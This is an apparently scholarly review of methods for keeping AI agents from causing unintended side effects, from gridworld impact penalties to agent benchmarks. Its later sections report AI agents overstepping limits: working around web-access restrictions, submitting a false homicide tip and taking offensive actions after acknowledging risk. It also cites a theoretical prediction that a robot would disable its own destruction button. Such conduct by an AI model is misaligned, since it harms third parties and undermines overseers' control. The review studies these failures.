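Some researchers have tried to protect people's abilities without a distribution over what they want. A common measure is *empowerment*, roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens next. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in small gridworlds that also contained a bystander. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each, training each kind either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and serve it. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained ones reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 96 per cent when they served an inferred goal and 27 per cent when they maximised the user's empowerment.

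These figures depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. Because a random assistant would sometimes move the box, leaving it there counts as disempowerment, but it would not count as harm against an inaction baseline.

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where helping the user alone had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. The objective weighted the two people equally, and the researchers point out that there is no ground truth about whom to favour.

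*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes measuring a person's power by the goals they can achieve. For each possible goal, C is the discounted probability that the person would achieve it, given a model of how people really behave. The person's power is log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over those goals, with ζ above 1 so that reliable options count for more. Someone sure to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits of power. If the robot locks the storeroom and leaves them only one of those goals, their power falls to 0, even though the robot can still go anywhere.

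Their formula for combining people strongly protects those with the least power. At one setting, if a person loses their last bit, no gain to three other people who have one bit each can make up for it. But for any one person, every goal counts equally. Suppose the widow from the earlier example could achieve any of 1,024 goals, one of which is to keep the original bath water. If the robot kicks over the bucket, 1,023 remain, a loss of about 0.0014 bits out of 10. If the robot gave her some trivial new option in exchange, she would lose no bits. Krakovna and colleagues had raised the same objection to penalising lost empowerment in 2020, since it doesn't penalise the loss of one reachable state if the agent makes another reachable instead.

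Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could replace the equal weights with a learned distribution over goals. Their results so far are theoretical. They predict that the robot would usually let people pause it, but under most settings would disable a button that destroys it, because people who rely on its help would lose that help permanently. The off-switch problem therefore recurs even though the measure includes only human power.

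*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" doesn't change what it learns. Some information about harm therefore has to come from outside the learner, so the paper supplies the labels. In its small test world, people ask for water and need it within two steps. A fixed table gives a grade of 0 for poisoned water, 0.2 for missing the deadline and 1 for anything harmless. Three grades are enough because so little can happen to anyone in that world. The agent judges each action by the worst harm it may then be unable to avoid. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, only replacing the water passes, because doing anything else first would leave too little time. In a test that also included speech, networks with this safeguard caused no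 avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

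## Can the values be learned from people or from the state of the world?

People can supply the information about harm that a prior over goals lacks. They can answer questions, correct the agent or compare two outcomes, and the state of the rooms they live in already reflects some of their preferences. Lindner and colleagues list methods that learn from such evidence as alternatives to impact penalties, because they estimate R_env more directly than a penalty that uses the size of a change as a stand-in. A designer can also use the results inside a penalty, as auxiliary reward functions or as weights on them. Either way, the method has to assign some value to states that nobody has commented on, and methods differ greatly in how they do this.

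### An unbroken vase as evidence

A household robot usually arrives in a room where somebody has already been living. Shah and colleagues used this fact to build an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot gets one snapshot of the room, s₀, and looks for the preferences that best explain how the room got that way.

The algorithm also needs a model of how the room works, an estimate of how many steps T the resident, Alice, has been acting, and a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights θ. The probability of the snapshot is then a sum over everything Alice might have done:

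p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(path | θ), over all T-step paths that end in s₀

Alice is only approximately rational in this model. She picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value to her, so she usually avoids large losses but is careless about small ones. RLSP returns the weights that maximise the snapshot's probability multiplied by a prior that favours weights near zero.

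Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, with the vase on the shortest route. As in the box example, the straight route is worth 44 to someone who doesn't care about the vase, and the detour is worth 42. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would take the detour 12 per cent of the time. If breaking it would lose her 10 points, she would take the detour more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A robot that starts with even odds that Alice cares about the vase, and finds it intact, should raise that probability to 89 per cent. After two crossings, the probability should be almost 99 per cent.

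Inverse reward design led to the opposite conclusion in a similar room because the designer had left the vase out of the written reward. The intact vase is better evidence, since Alice can protect a vase every day without thinking to mention it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a clean carpet next to a paved path. If people could also have reached their goal by crossing the carpet and nobody has walked on it, they were probably avoiding it.

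Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to a written reward that left something out, and tested the combined reward in small gridworlds. They compared this method with relative reachability and with a simpler penalty on any change in the features since the snapshot.

| World | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest route | Pass | Pass | Pass |
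| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples to harvest, with no written reward | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Train needs a battery, and the written reward mentions the train | Pass only with a small penalty | Pass only with a small penalty | Pass |
| Train needs a battery, and the written reward omits the train | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Pass | Pass | Fail |

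In the battery world, both impact penalties discourage using up a battery to run the train, because that is irreversible, even though Alice wants the train to run. RLSP uses the missing battery and the still-running train as evidence that she wants this. It also wrongly infers that she dislikes batteries, but this does no damage here. In the apple world, RLSP infers from two apples in a basket that Alice wants apples picked, and the robot starts picking more. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether people would want this, since a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

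RLSP failed in the last world because Alice had no reason to go near the vase. The vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the snapshot was no evidence either way. RLSP inferred a weight close to zero for the vase, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started. It then considered every possible starting point, including some from which she would have passed the vase, and inferred that she had avoided breaking it.

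If the estimate of T is too low, the robot learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it is too high, the robot still learns what to leave alone, but it underestimates what Alice wants done. For example, if it assumes that Alice took a hundred steps to collect two apples, it infers that she isn't very interested in apples.

Some preferences leave no trace of this kind. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did nothing to put it there, so RLSP would not infer the preference. This hardly matters for a household robot, but it could matter a lot for a chemical plant.

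The method can also lead to interference when the environment changes by itself. Shah and colleagues expect the inferred reward to favour keeping the room much as it was in the snapshot, because the algorithm assumes Alice was working towards that state. The algorithm coped with the toy train, whose constantly changing position is not evidence of what Alice wants, but a process that happens only once is harder to handle. For example, the owner of the sushi restaurant might walk past the dish several times without touching it, either to leave it for a customer or because they want it never to be eaten. A robot that infers the second motive has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

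### Learning the features as well

RLSP could protect the vase because its hand-written feature list included "number of broken vases". *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which replaces that list with features that a neural network learns by compressing and reconstructing observations.

The algorithm can't consider every possible past, so it samples some. Two further networks learn to predict which action led to a state and what the previous state was. The algorithm uses these predictions to step back from the snapshot, then simulates forwards from there using its current estimate of Alice's preferences. If that estimate gives broken vases a high reward, the forward runs will break the vase while the backward runs keep it intact. The algorithm then lowers the reward for broken vases and repeats the process until the two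 sets of runs match.

The researchers tested this in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained a policy on the true reward, gave Deep RLSP between 1 and 50 snapshots of that policy in action, and measured how much true reward an agent earned using the inferred reward function. For a two-legged "cheetah" running forwards, the original policy earned 13,236, while Deep RLSP reached 4,591 from one snapshot and 6,917 from ten. For running backwards, the corresponding figures were 13,361, 5,730 and 7,917.

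A much cruder method rewarded the agent for having features like those in the snapshot. It scored 12,443 on backward running from a single snapshot, more than twice as much as Deep RLSP. It failed at balancing a pendulum, scoring 6 out of 1,000 while Deep RLSP scored 303. Reconstructing the past therefore helped on some tasks and not on others. A snapshot of a running body includes the speed of every joint, which may be most of the information needed to learn running.

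None of this tested whether learned features help prevent side effects. Lindner, Shah and colleagues went back to the hand-written features when they returned to the original gridworlds. A door in those worlds is just a particular square, and a network that compresses observations has no way to learn that this square matters.

The features can't be learned from the snapshot either, because a single state contains too little information. A network that learned its own features might give a reward of 1 to the exact state it saw and 0 to everything else, which would make every change equally bad. Deep RLSP also assumes that one person arranged the environment, but a shared kitchen reflects compromises between several people. Even one person's bedroom may be messy only because they have been too busy to clean it.

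### Asking what the robot may change

A robot could avoid some of this guesswork by asking people what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of an environment into three groups: those the robot may change, those it must leave alone, and those it hasn't been told whether it may change. The robot treats the third group as forbidden until someone gives permission.

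Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. In one example, it has to reach a switch in an office with doors, boxes and a carpet. It plans the best route as if it were allowed to disturb every unknown feature, notes which ones that route would disturb, then forbids those and plans again. Only the carpet, two boxes and one door could affect its plans. The robot would have no reason to move the third box or open the far door even if everything were allowed.

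If the robot may ask only one question about a few features, it picks the one with the smallest possible *regret*, meaning the task reward it could miss by not having asked a different question. Suppose that, compared with a slow but permitted route, crossing the carpet would earn 10 more points and moving a box would earn 8 more, but the robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet and the answer is no, it may have missed 8 points, whereas if it asks about the box, it may have missed 10, so it asks about the carpet.

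Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found the question with the least regret, as an exhaustive search would, but in less time. Its advantage over a greedy shortcut was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The choice of carpets hardly matters when the robot can ask about nearly all of them.

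The robot in that study always had a permitted route to fall back on. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot starts without a route it knows is permitted. It has a probability for each feature that changing it is allowed, and it asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted route or can prove that none exists.

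Suppose both routes go through the same door, after which one crosses a red carpet and the other a blue one. The robot may open the door with probability 0.5, and each carpet is free with probability 0.6. If it asks about the door first, half the time the answer is no and it can stop. Otherwise it asks about one carpet and, if necessary, the other:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions on average

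A robot that asks about the route most likely to be allowed starts with a carpet and needs 2.24 questions on average. The best order depends on the probabilities. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and each carpet with only 0.1, starting with the door takes 2.71 questions on average and starting with a carpet takes 2.09, because the robot knows there is no route once both carpets are refused.

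In random 6 × 6 worlds with 10 to 14 carpets, the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared needed roughly 1.5 to 3 questions on average. Their two heuristics came close to the best possible number. Finding the exact best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, while the heuristics were much faster. The number of questions is small because it depends on how many features lie in the robot's way, not on how many states the world has.

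This approach handles preferences the designer forgot to specify well, as long as the relevant feature is on the list. For example, the robot won't cross the carpet without permission, even if the designer never thought about keeping it clean. But the robot can poison the groundwater without asking if groundwater isn't on the list.

The answers also don't show how bad one side effect is compared with another, or with failing at the task. A robot forbidden to break a jam jar follows that rule as strictly as it would a ban on breaking a museum piece. If it can reach a fire only by breaking the jar, it reports that it has no safe plan.

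Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. A permitted plan must never enter a state where a feature the robot is forbidden to change differs from its starting value, so the rule has the same weakness as a starting-state baseline. Unless someone had said that the sushi may change, the robot would have to stop the customer from eating it or conclude that no safe plan exists.

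### Learning a penalty from feedback

Yes-or-no permission is too coarse when some damage is acceptable. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, have the agent learn a separate penalty after deployment. The agent collects feedback on its actions, fits a model that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has judged, and then replans.

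The agent puts the task first instead of subtracting the penalty from the task reward. The designer sets a *slack*, δ, the amount of task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. The agent then picks the policy with the lowest learned penalty among those that come within δ of the best possible task reward.

In the box example, the detour lowers the robot's score by 2 points. A slack of 2 allows that loss, so the robot takes the detour even if it has learned only a tiny penalty for breaking the vase. A slack of 1 doesn't allow it, so the robot breaks the vase even if the learned penalty is 10,000. With an ordinary penalty weight λ, the robot would have compared the 10,000 with the 2 points.

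The advantage is that nobody has to convert minutes of delay into cleaning costs, and the user knows in advance how much performance the robot can lose. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's 2022 paper restricts the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as dirt on a rug. A fixed slack is the wrong rule for serious harm. The paper also gives a way to estimate the smallest slack that avoids the side effect, so the designer can at least see how much performance the robot would have to lose to avoid it.

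A shorter 2020 version, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, reports that the method reduced side effects in three test domains. Saisubramanian and colleagues also found that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases, which affect the side effects the agent identifies. This is partly because corrections given while the robot works cover only the places it goes, and demonstrations of the task cover only the places a careful person goes.

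The way a robot interprets feedback can also add errors. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a robot choose among seven kinds of feedback. The robot records each action as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. In their example, breaking a vase is mildly harmful on a carpet and severely harmful on a hard floor. The table lists five of the seven kinds, and the other two are versions of approval and correction in which the person also says how bad the effect is.

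| What the person does | What the robot records as severely harmful | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or rejects an action | Any rejected action | Mild harm gets the severe penalty |
| Replaces the robot's action with a better one | Every action except the replacement | Harmless alternatives get the severe penalty |
| Picks the safer of two actions | The other action | If both are harmless, one gets a penalty; if both are harmful, one gets none |
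| Demonstrates a safe action | The robot's own choice, if it differs | A harmless difference gets the severe penalty |
| Looks at part of the scene | Actions whose outcomes lie elsewhere | Harm in the place the person is looking at gets no penalty |

Suppose the robot has five actions and only one would break the vase. It picks that one, and the person corrects it by choosing another. The robot then records every action except the person's choice as severely harmful, which is wrong for three of the four. These errors arise even though Anand and Saisubramanian assume the feedback is always accurate.

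Their method tries to learn as much as possible from a limited number of questions. It groups similar states together and asks more often in groups where recent answers contradicted the robot's predictions. It also weighs how much effort each kind of feedback takes and how likely the person is to give it. In simulations of four domains, the robot needed relatively little feedback to learn to reduce side effects. The method no longer uses a slack and instead combines the task reward and the learned penalty in a weighted sum.

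The robot starts out assuming that none of its actions has side effects. Unlike Zhang's robot, which would stop at an unfamiliar carpet, this one would walk across it until a person objected or the model linked the carpet to something they had objected to before. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, note that feedback is often expensive and that learning depends on how the agent represents its state. If a rug doesn't appear in the robot's description of the room, it can't learn from feedback to avoid rugs in general. They propose that the person change the room instead, for instance by moving the rug, so that the robot does less damage without learning anything.

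These methods also concern effects that appear immediately after an action. If a leak reaches the river a month later, nobody is there to reject the action that caused it. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach, including the slack, to damage caused by several agents' combined actions. In two test domains, agents that coordinated caused less of this damage than agents that didn't.

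### Repairing a written reward

The feedback methods described so far all learn a penalty from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead starts with the designer's reward function and uses feedback only to correct it. A neural network learns the correction, g, from people's preferences, and g is added to the original reward.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and shows people pairs of episodes, one from that policy and one from a *reference policy*, such as an imitation of human drivers. They say which episode they prefer. The method assumes they choose an episode more reliably the further its total reward exceeds the other's:

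P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total reward of first − total reward of second)))

Then it adjusts g to fit their answers, subject to two restrictions that weaken over later rounds. If the written reward already ranked a pair correctly, g should stay close to zero on both episodes. If it ranked them wrongly, g should stay close to zero on the episode that people preferred, so the method corrects the ranking mainly by lowering g on the other episode.

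At the chemical plant, the written values missed 60 points of harm from reaction C, so they gave it a score of 11 and the harmless reaction B a score of 10. Suppose B is the reference. The system runs C, people see the damage and choose B, and g lowers C's score. If the system then finds another reaction with a missed harm, people judge that reaction in the next round. The method looks for errors where the system is exploiting them, so the designer doesn't need to guess where they are.

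The researchers tested it on four environments also used by Laidlaw and colleagues: traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin and tomato watering. They ran each method three times and scaled the results so that the reference policy scored 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scored 1. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments. These policies also matched or beat those from every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. After only two rounds, the method led in every environment except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch.

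Without the restrictions on g, the repaired reward also rose for poor actions that the reference policy happened to take, and results became less stable in every environment. The method matched or beat the alternatives even with a random reference policy. In the insulin simulation, however, training on the finished reward for much longer eventually made the policy worse, so the reward still contained some exploitable errors.

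The preferences in these tests came from a computer that knew the true reward and judged whole episodes by it, with some random error. A real person reviewing a day of plant operation might not notice a colourless poison. The method also has to produce the harmful behaviour before anyone can reject it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real river.

A repaired reward may still be wrong for an impact measure. Lowering the reward for C from 11 to 5.4 is enough to predict that people choose B 99 per cent of the time, though C's true value is −49. The agent now runs the right reaction, but a value function built on that reward would still miss most of the harm, because people's choices are stronger evidence of which option is better than of how much better it is.

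### Weights on states

Krakovna and colleagues suggested that human feedback could also set the weights in relative reachability, but there are usually too many states for people to judge one by one. A designer could instead give each feature a factor and multiply the factors to get each state's weight. In the earlier example of the room with the museum piece and the jam jar, a factor of 3 for an intact museum piece and 1 for an intact jar reproduces the original weights.

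The choice of question matters. Almost everyone would rather have a jam jar or a museum piece intact than broken, so asking about each object separately doesn't show which is worth more. Finding that out requires asking people to compare the two losses directly, or to say how long a detour they would accept to save each object. The detour question gives an exchange rate, but only for objects somebody thought to ask about.

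### States without evidence

Feedback covers states that people have seen or can imagine, and a method has to generalise to the rest. High accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence that it will generalise well. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, one network learned to judge harm from examples that reflected another network's current behaviour. The first network's error was about one in a million on those cases, but between 13 and 27 per cent across all combinations of situation and action. Including actions that the other network hadn't chosen closed the gap. This was possible because the world was small enough to list every combination and a program could label them all.

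Krakovna thinks a built-in penalty on side effects may generalise better than preferences learned from feedback alone, and could serve as a prior for learning them. RLSP shows how this might work. Its prior pulls the weight on broken vases towards zero, so when Alice's route gives no evidence about the distant vase, the robot ends up indifferent to it. If the prior were instead centred on a loss of 10 points for each broken object, that loss would remain in the absence of evidence, and the robot would walk around the vase. Feedback from people could still override the prior, for instance by letting the robot use up a battery to keep the train running.

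A prior like this would also discourage welcome changes until someone approved them, and people rarely give feedback on improvements nobody has thought of yet.

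## Can language models supply the missing values?

People can't give feedback on states nobody has imagined, but they have written about a great many things going wrong. Designers can use a language model trained on that writing to get judgements they never listed, such as that a broken vase is worse than a dented carpet, or that nobody should delete the only copy of a file. If such judgements are reliable, they could fill in values where questions, demonstrations and snapshots provide no evidence.

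### What the training text might provide

A language model that reads a description of the chemical plant's waste might mention the forgotten groundwater unprompted. It would probably get the signs right, since many people have written that removing carbon dioxide from the air would be welcome. It probably wouldn't prefer a building at 60 °C to one at 21 °C. Even the non-additive values of the two database copies are easy to describe in words: losing one copy hardly matters, but losing both is a disaster.

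The model also doesn't have to score every state in advance, because an agent considers only a tiny fraction of them and the model can score a description of each one as it comes up. Schimpf and Fluri wanted blanket statements that protect states nobody has considered, and what a model has learned about what people object to may be the nearest thing available. Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective needs an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants, but much of that information could come from the model's training text.

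General knowledge isn't enough when a value depends on one person's history. A language model's training text won't reveal that a particular bucket holds the water from a dead husband's last bath, so somebody has to include that fact in the model's input. The model also can't flag a colourless poison that the plant's sensors don't detect.

### A model that writes or scores another agent's reward

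A designer can put these judgements into the reward function of a separate agent. The simplest way is to ask a language model to write that function as a program. This takes one request, but the program is still a fixed list of terms, and the model can leave out the vase just as a person can. Alternatively, the model can judge what the agent does during training and react to damage nobody anticipated. It then has to make far more judgements, and the agent will tend to find the ones the model gets wrong, as the plant's system found reaction C.

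*Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues trained drones to position mobile network access points. The reward had one part for communication and another for the drones' positions, which was based on a language model. The average data rate was up to 15 per cent higher than in a version without a language model, and the number of connected devices was up to 20 per cent higher.

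This looks like the split between R_task and R_env, except that both parts served the task. The result supports using a language model's score to train another agent, but it provides little evidence about side effects. To test those, the experiment would need to include a harm that the communication reward ignores, such as drones disturbing nesting birds, and count how often the language model's part of the reward prevented it.

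The same tutorial describes *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, in which a reward model learns from AI-generated data. If that data consists of comparisons, it shows which of two outcomes is better but not by how much, so a designer building an impact penalty would still have to ask the language model for exchange rates.

ToolEmu, a 2024 test, provides some older evidence on how well language models recognise damage. It used language models both to imitate an agent's tools, so that risky actions had no real consequences, and to judge the results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that even the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time, and that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified were confirmed as real-world risks. Almost a third were therefore false alarms, though the imitation tools may have caused some of them.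 False alarms make an agent too careful, but missed damage is worse, and checking the identified failures can't show how much damage the judge missed. The error rate may also be out of date, because language models have improved a great deal since 2024.

### Agents that judge their own actions

The other approach uses no separate reward. The agent is itself a language model with access to tools such as an email account, and it has to rely on its own judgement to avoid damage the user never mentioned.

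*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contains one of four traps:

- **Ambiguity:** the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, and Alice has sent two with that subject.
- **Wrong target:** the user wants a reply to the latest request, and the mailbox also holds an older request and a similar one from someone else.
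- **Cascade:** the user moves a meeting that includes outside partners, and the agent might send them invitations nobody asked for.
- **Overreach:** the user wants a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent might also comment on the internal ticket.

A program replays every change the agent made and counts as collateral damage any that the user didn't authorise, except for a few bookkeeping changes. On the ambiguous tasks, the system prompt instructs the agent to ask before doing anything, so any change at all counts.

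The researchers ran 11 models once on each task. The table shows six of them, with all figures in per cent.

| Model | Runs that met the goal | Runs with collateral damage | Ambiguous tasks where it acted without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
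| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 60.0 |
| All 11 models | 89.2 | 15.2 | 38.8 |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal almost equally often, but DeepSeek caused collateral damage about three times as often. Task success is a poor guide to side effects here, as it was in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds.

Most of the damage came from models guessing on ambiguous tasks. They caused collateral damage in 38.8 per cent of runs on these tasks, compared with 6.5 to 11 per cent on tasks with the other three traps. They acted without asking 76.1 per cent of the time when the ambiguous item was part of something larger, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting, and 10.6 per cent of the time when it stood largely alone.

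The paper also reports that 12.8 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This figure includes the ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as successful. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Agents that complete a task properly but also cause damage are therefore less common than the first figure suggests.

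SABench measures whether the agent had permission for a change, not whether the change did harm, which puts it closer to Krakovna's definition of a side effect than to Turner's. A stray comment on an internal ticket and a private email sent to the wrong company both count as collateral damage. Counting only changes that outsiders can see halves the overall rate, to 7.6 per cent. People also disagree about how far a user's permission extends. When three annotators reviewed a sample of changes, a majority agreed with SABench's verdict on 72 of 78, but they reached no majority on some others. They thought the agent needed to ask on only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they reviewed.

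Even so, the results suggest that a model's general knowledge does not already keep it from causing side effects. Forwarding the wrong email to an outsider is an ordinary mistake, and the instructions told the models how to avoid it. The 11 models were no longer the newest when the paper appeared in October 2026, so current rates may be lower.

### Small agents and irreversible tools

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, studied small open models, mainly Qwen3-4B. Every tool in their test world, EffectWorld, has a declared effect: it only computes something, reads data, makes a change that the agent can correct later, or does something irreversible. Irreversible actions include deleting data, paying for an order and sending email, which recipients can't unread. The system prompt tells the model to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible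 action.

On 498 office tasks, the original Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation. It asked before two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email, and it changed unrelated items in 10 per cent of tasks. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it completed more than 99 per cent of these tasks and stopped taking irreversible actions without confirmation.

The habit of asking first did not carry over well to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych gave the models 547 online-shopping tasks with tools that had not appeared in training. The original model took 7 unconfirmed irreversible actions, while two versions with the office training took 24 and 37. The trained versions were better at shopping overall but worse at asking before they spent the user's money. When the task was to buy something, they paid without asking on 13 to 19 of 28 tasks.

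One explanation was that the model had learned to ask before using particular tools, regardless of what they did. By default, it saw only each tool's name, description and parameters, not the tool's declared effect. The researchers therefore trained another version with the effects written into the descriptions and some of the tools renamed. Unconfirmed actions on the shopping tasks fell from 24 to 19, but the difference was not statistically significant.

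Training that contrasted good actions with bad ones did better, reducing unconfirmed actions to 5. But the resulting model completed only 67 per cent of the shopping tasks, compared with 84 per cent for a control given the same amount of extra training without the contrasts. All versions, including the original model, scored zero on tasks that required asking which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant.

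### Agents on real systems

A stray email in a simulated office reaches nobody, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases that involved real systems. In the company's own tests and internal work, its Claude models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits on their web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact, and it notified the agencies.

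In one case especially relevant to missing values, Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. The website contained no description. Philadelphia police later found the tip in their records, where a filter had marked it as spam.

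According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. This omission resembles the forgotten vase, except that the specification was written in English instead of numbers. A language model's general knowledge was supposed to fill this kind of gap, especially since most people would call a false lead in a murder case "destructive".

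Most of the other cases followed a different pattern, in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls this "persistence". Somebody had already expressed a preference by setting up the restriction, so the value was not missing in the way the vase's value was. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

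### Ignorance, misjudgement or disregard

An agent can do damage because it fails to predict the consequences of its action, because it predicts them but gives them too little weight, or because it judges them correctly and acts anyway. Anyone who wants to use language models as a source of values needs to know which of these is happening. A model that judges harm correctly but doesn't act on its judgements could still supply them to another agent, whereas a model that misjudges harm would pass on its mistakes.

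Agents cause some of the damage because they lack information. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the same request had arrived twice. In one comparison, safeguards that let the system recognise a repeated request cut the rate from 28 to 4 per cent. The ambiguous tasks in SABench involve a different kind of missing information. An agent that forwards one of Alice's two emails has information about what forwarding does but not about which email the user wants.

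Better information doesn't solve the whole problem. Writing "irreversible" effects into the tool descriptions made little difference in EffectWorld. In SABench, collateral damage fell by 52 to 71 per cent on a set of 115 tasks when the researchers gave three models a policy of seeking confirmation. The policy gave the models no new information about the consequences of their actions, but this doesn't show that they had already recognised the harm, because a model can follow such a policy by asking about everything. Task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, which is consistent with the models asking indiscriminately.

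Cybersecurity tests provide the best evidence of agents acting despite a known risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so at first their actions look like the result of ignorance.

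Anthropic then edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions, so in at least one case, correcting the model's information was not enough to prevent them. But the model may still have judged the risk acceptable, because it rated the harm as unlikely or as less important than finishing the exercise. Either would be a misjudgement rather than disregard for a correct judgement.

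In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute had Mythos 5 retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, because the task involved attacking computers and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In its assessment of the four earlier cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as severe. That search doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs either, because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to cause an incident.

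The evidence therefore suggests that ignorance is part of the explanation, and it shows that at least one model will act after acknowledging a risk. It doesn't show whether a model that does this has misjudged how bad the harm would be or disregarded it. The false police tip could be either, because Anthropic's account of what Claude wrote on the form doesn't establish how bad Claude thought a false tip would be.

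A more informative experiment would test the same model twice. First, researchers would describe the situation and ask the model what each action would cause and how much people would mind. Then they would put the model in that situation with a task to finish. If it condemned the false tip in the first test but sent it in the second, it would have disregarded a harm it could recognise. Kovalenko and Redchych mention a benchmark, R-Judge, that covers part of the first test by checking whether a model can recognise a risky sequence of actions.

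### From a judgement to a penalty

If models judge better than they act, it makes sense to use one model's judgements to restrain another agent. These judgements could enter a value-difference penalty in several ways. The language model could set the weights on a list of goals, giving the museum piece more weight than the jam jar. It could write an auxiliary reward function to use in place of R_env. Or it could score descriptions of the actual state and the baseline state directly, and those scores would replace the computed values.

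The designer has to be clear about whether the language model is estimating rewards or values. If the model scores a room 10 points lower because a vase is broken, that difference may already include the effect of the vase staying broken. Subtracting those 10 points from the reward at every step would then count the permanence twice.

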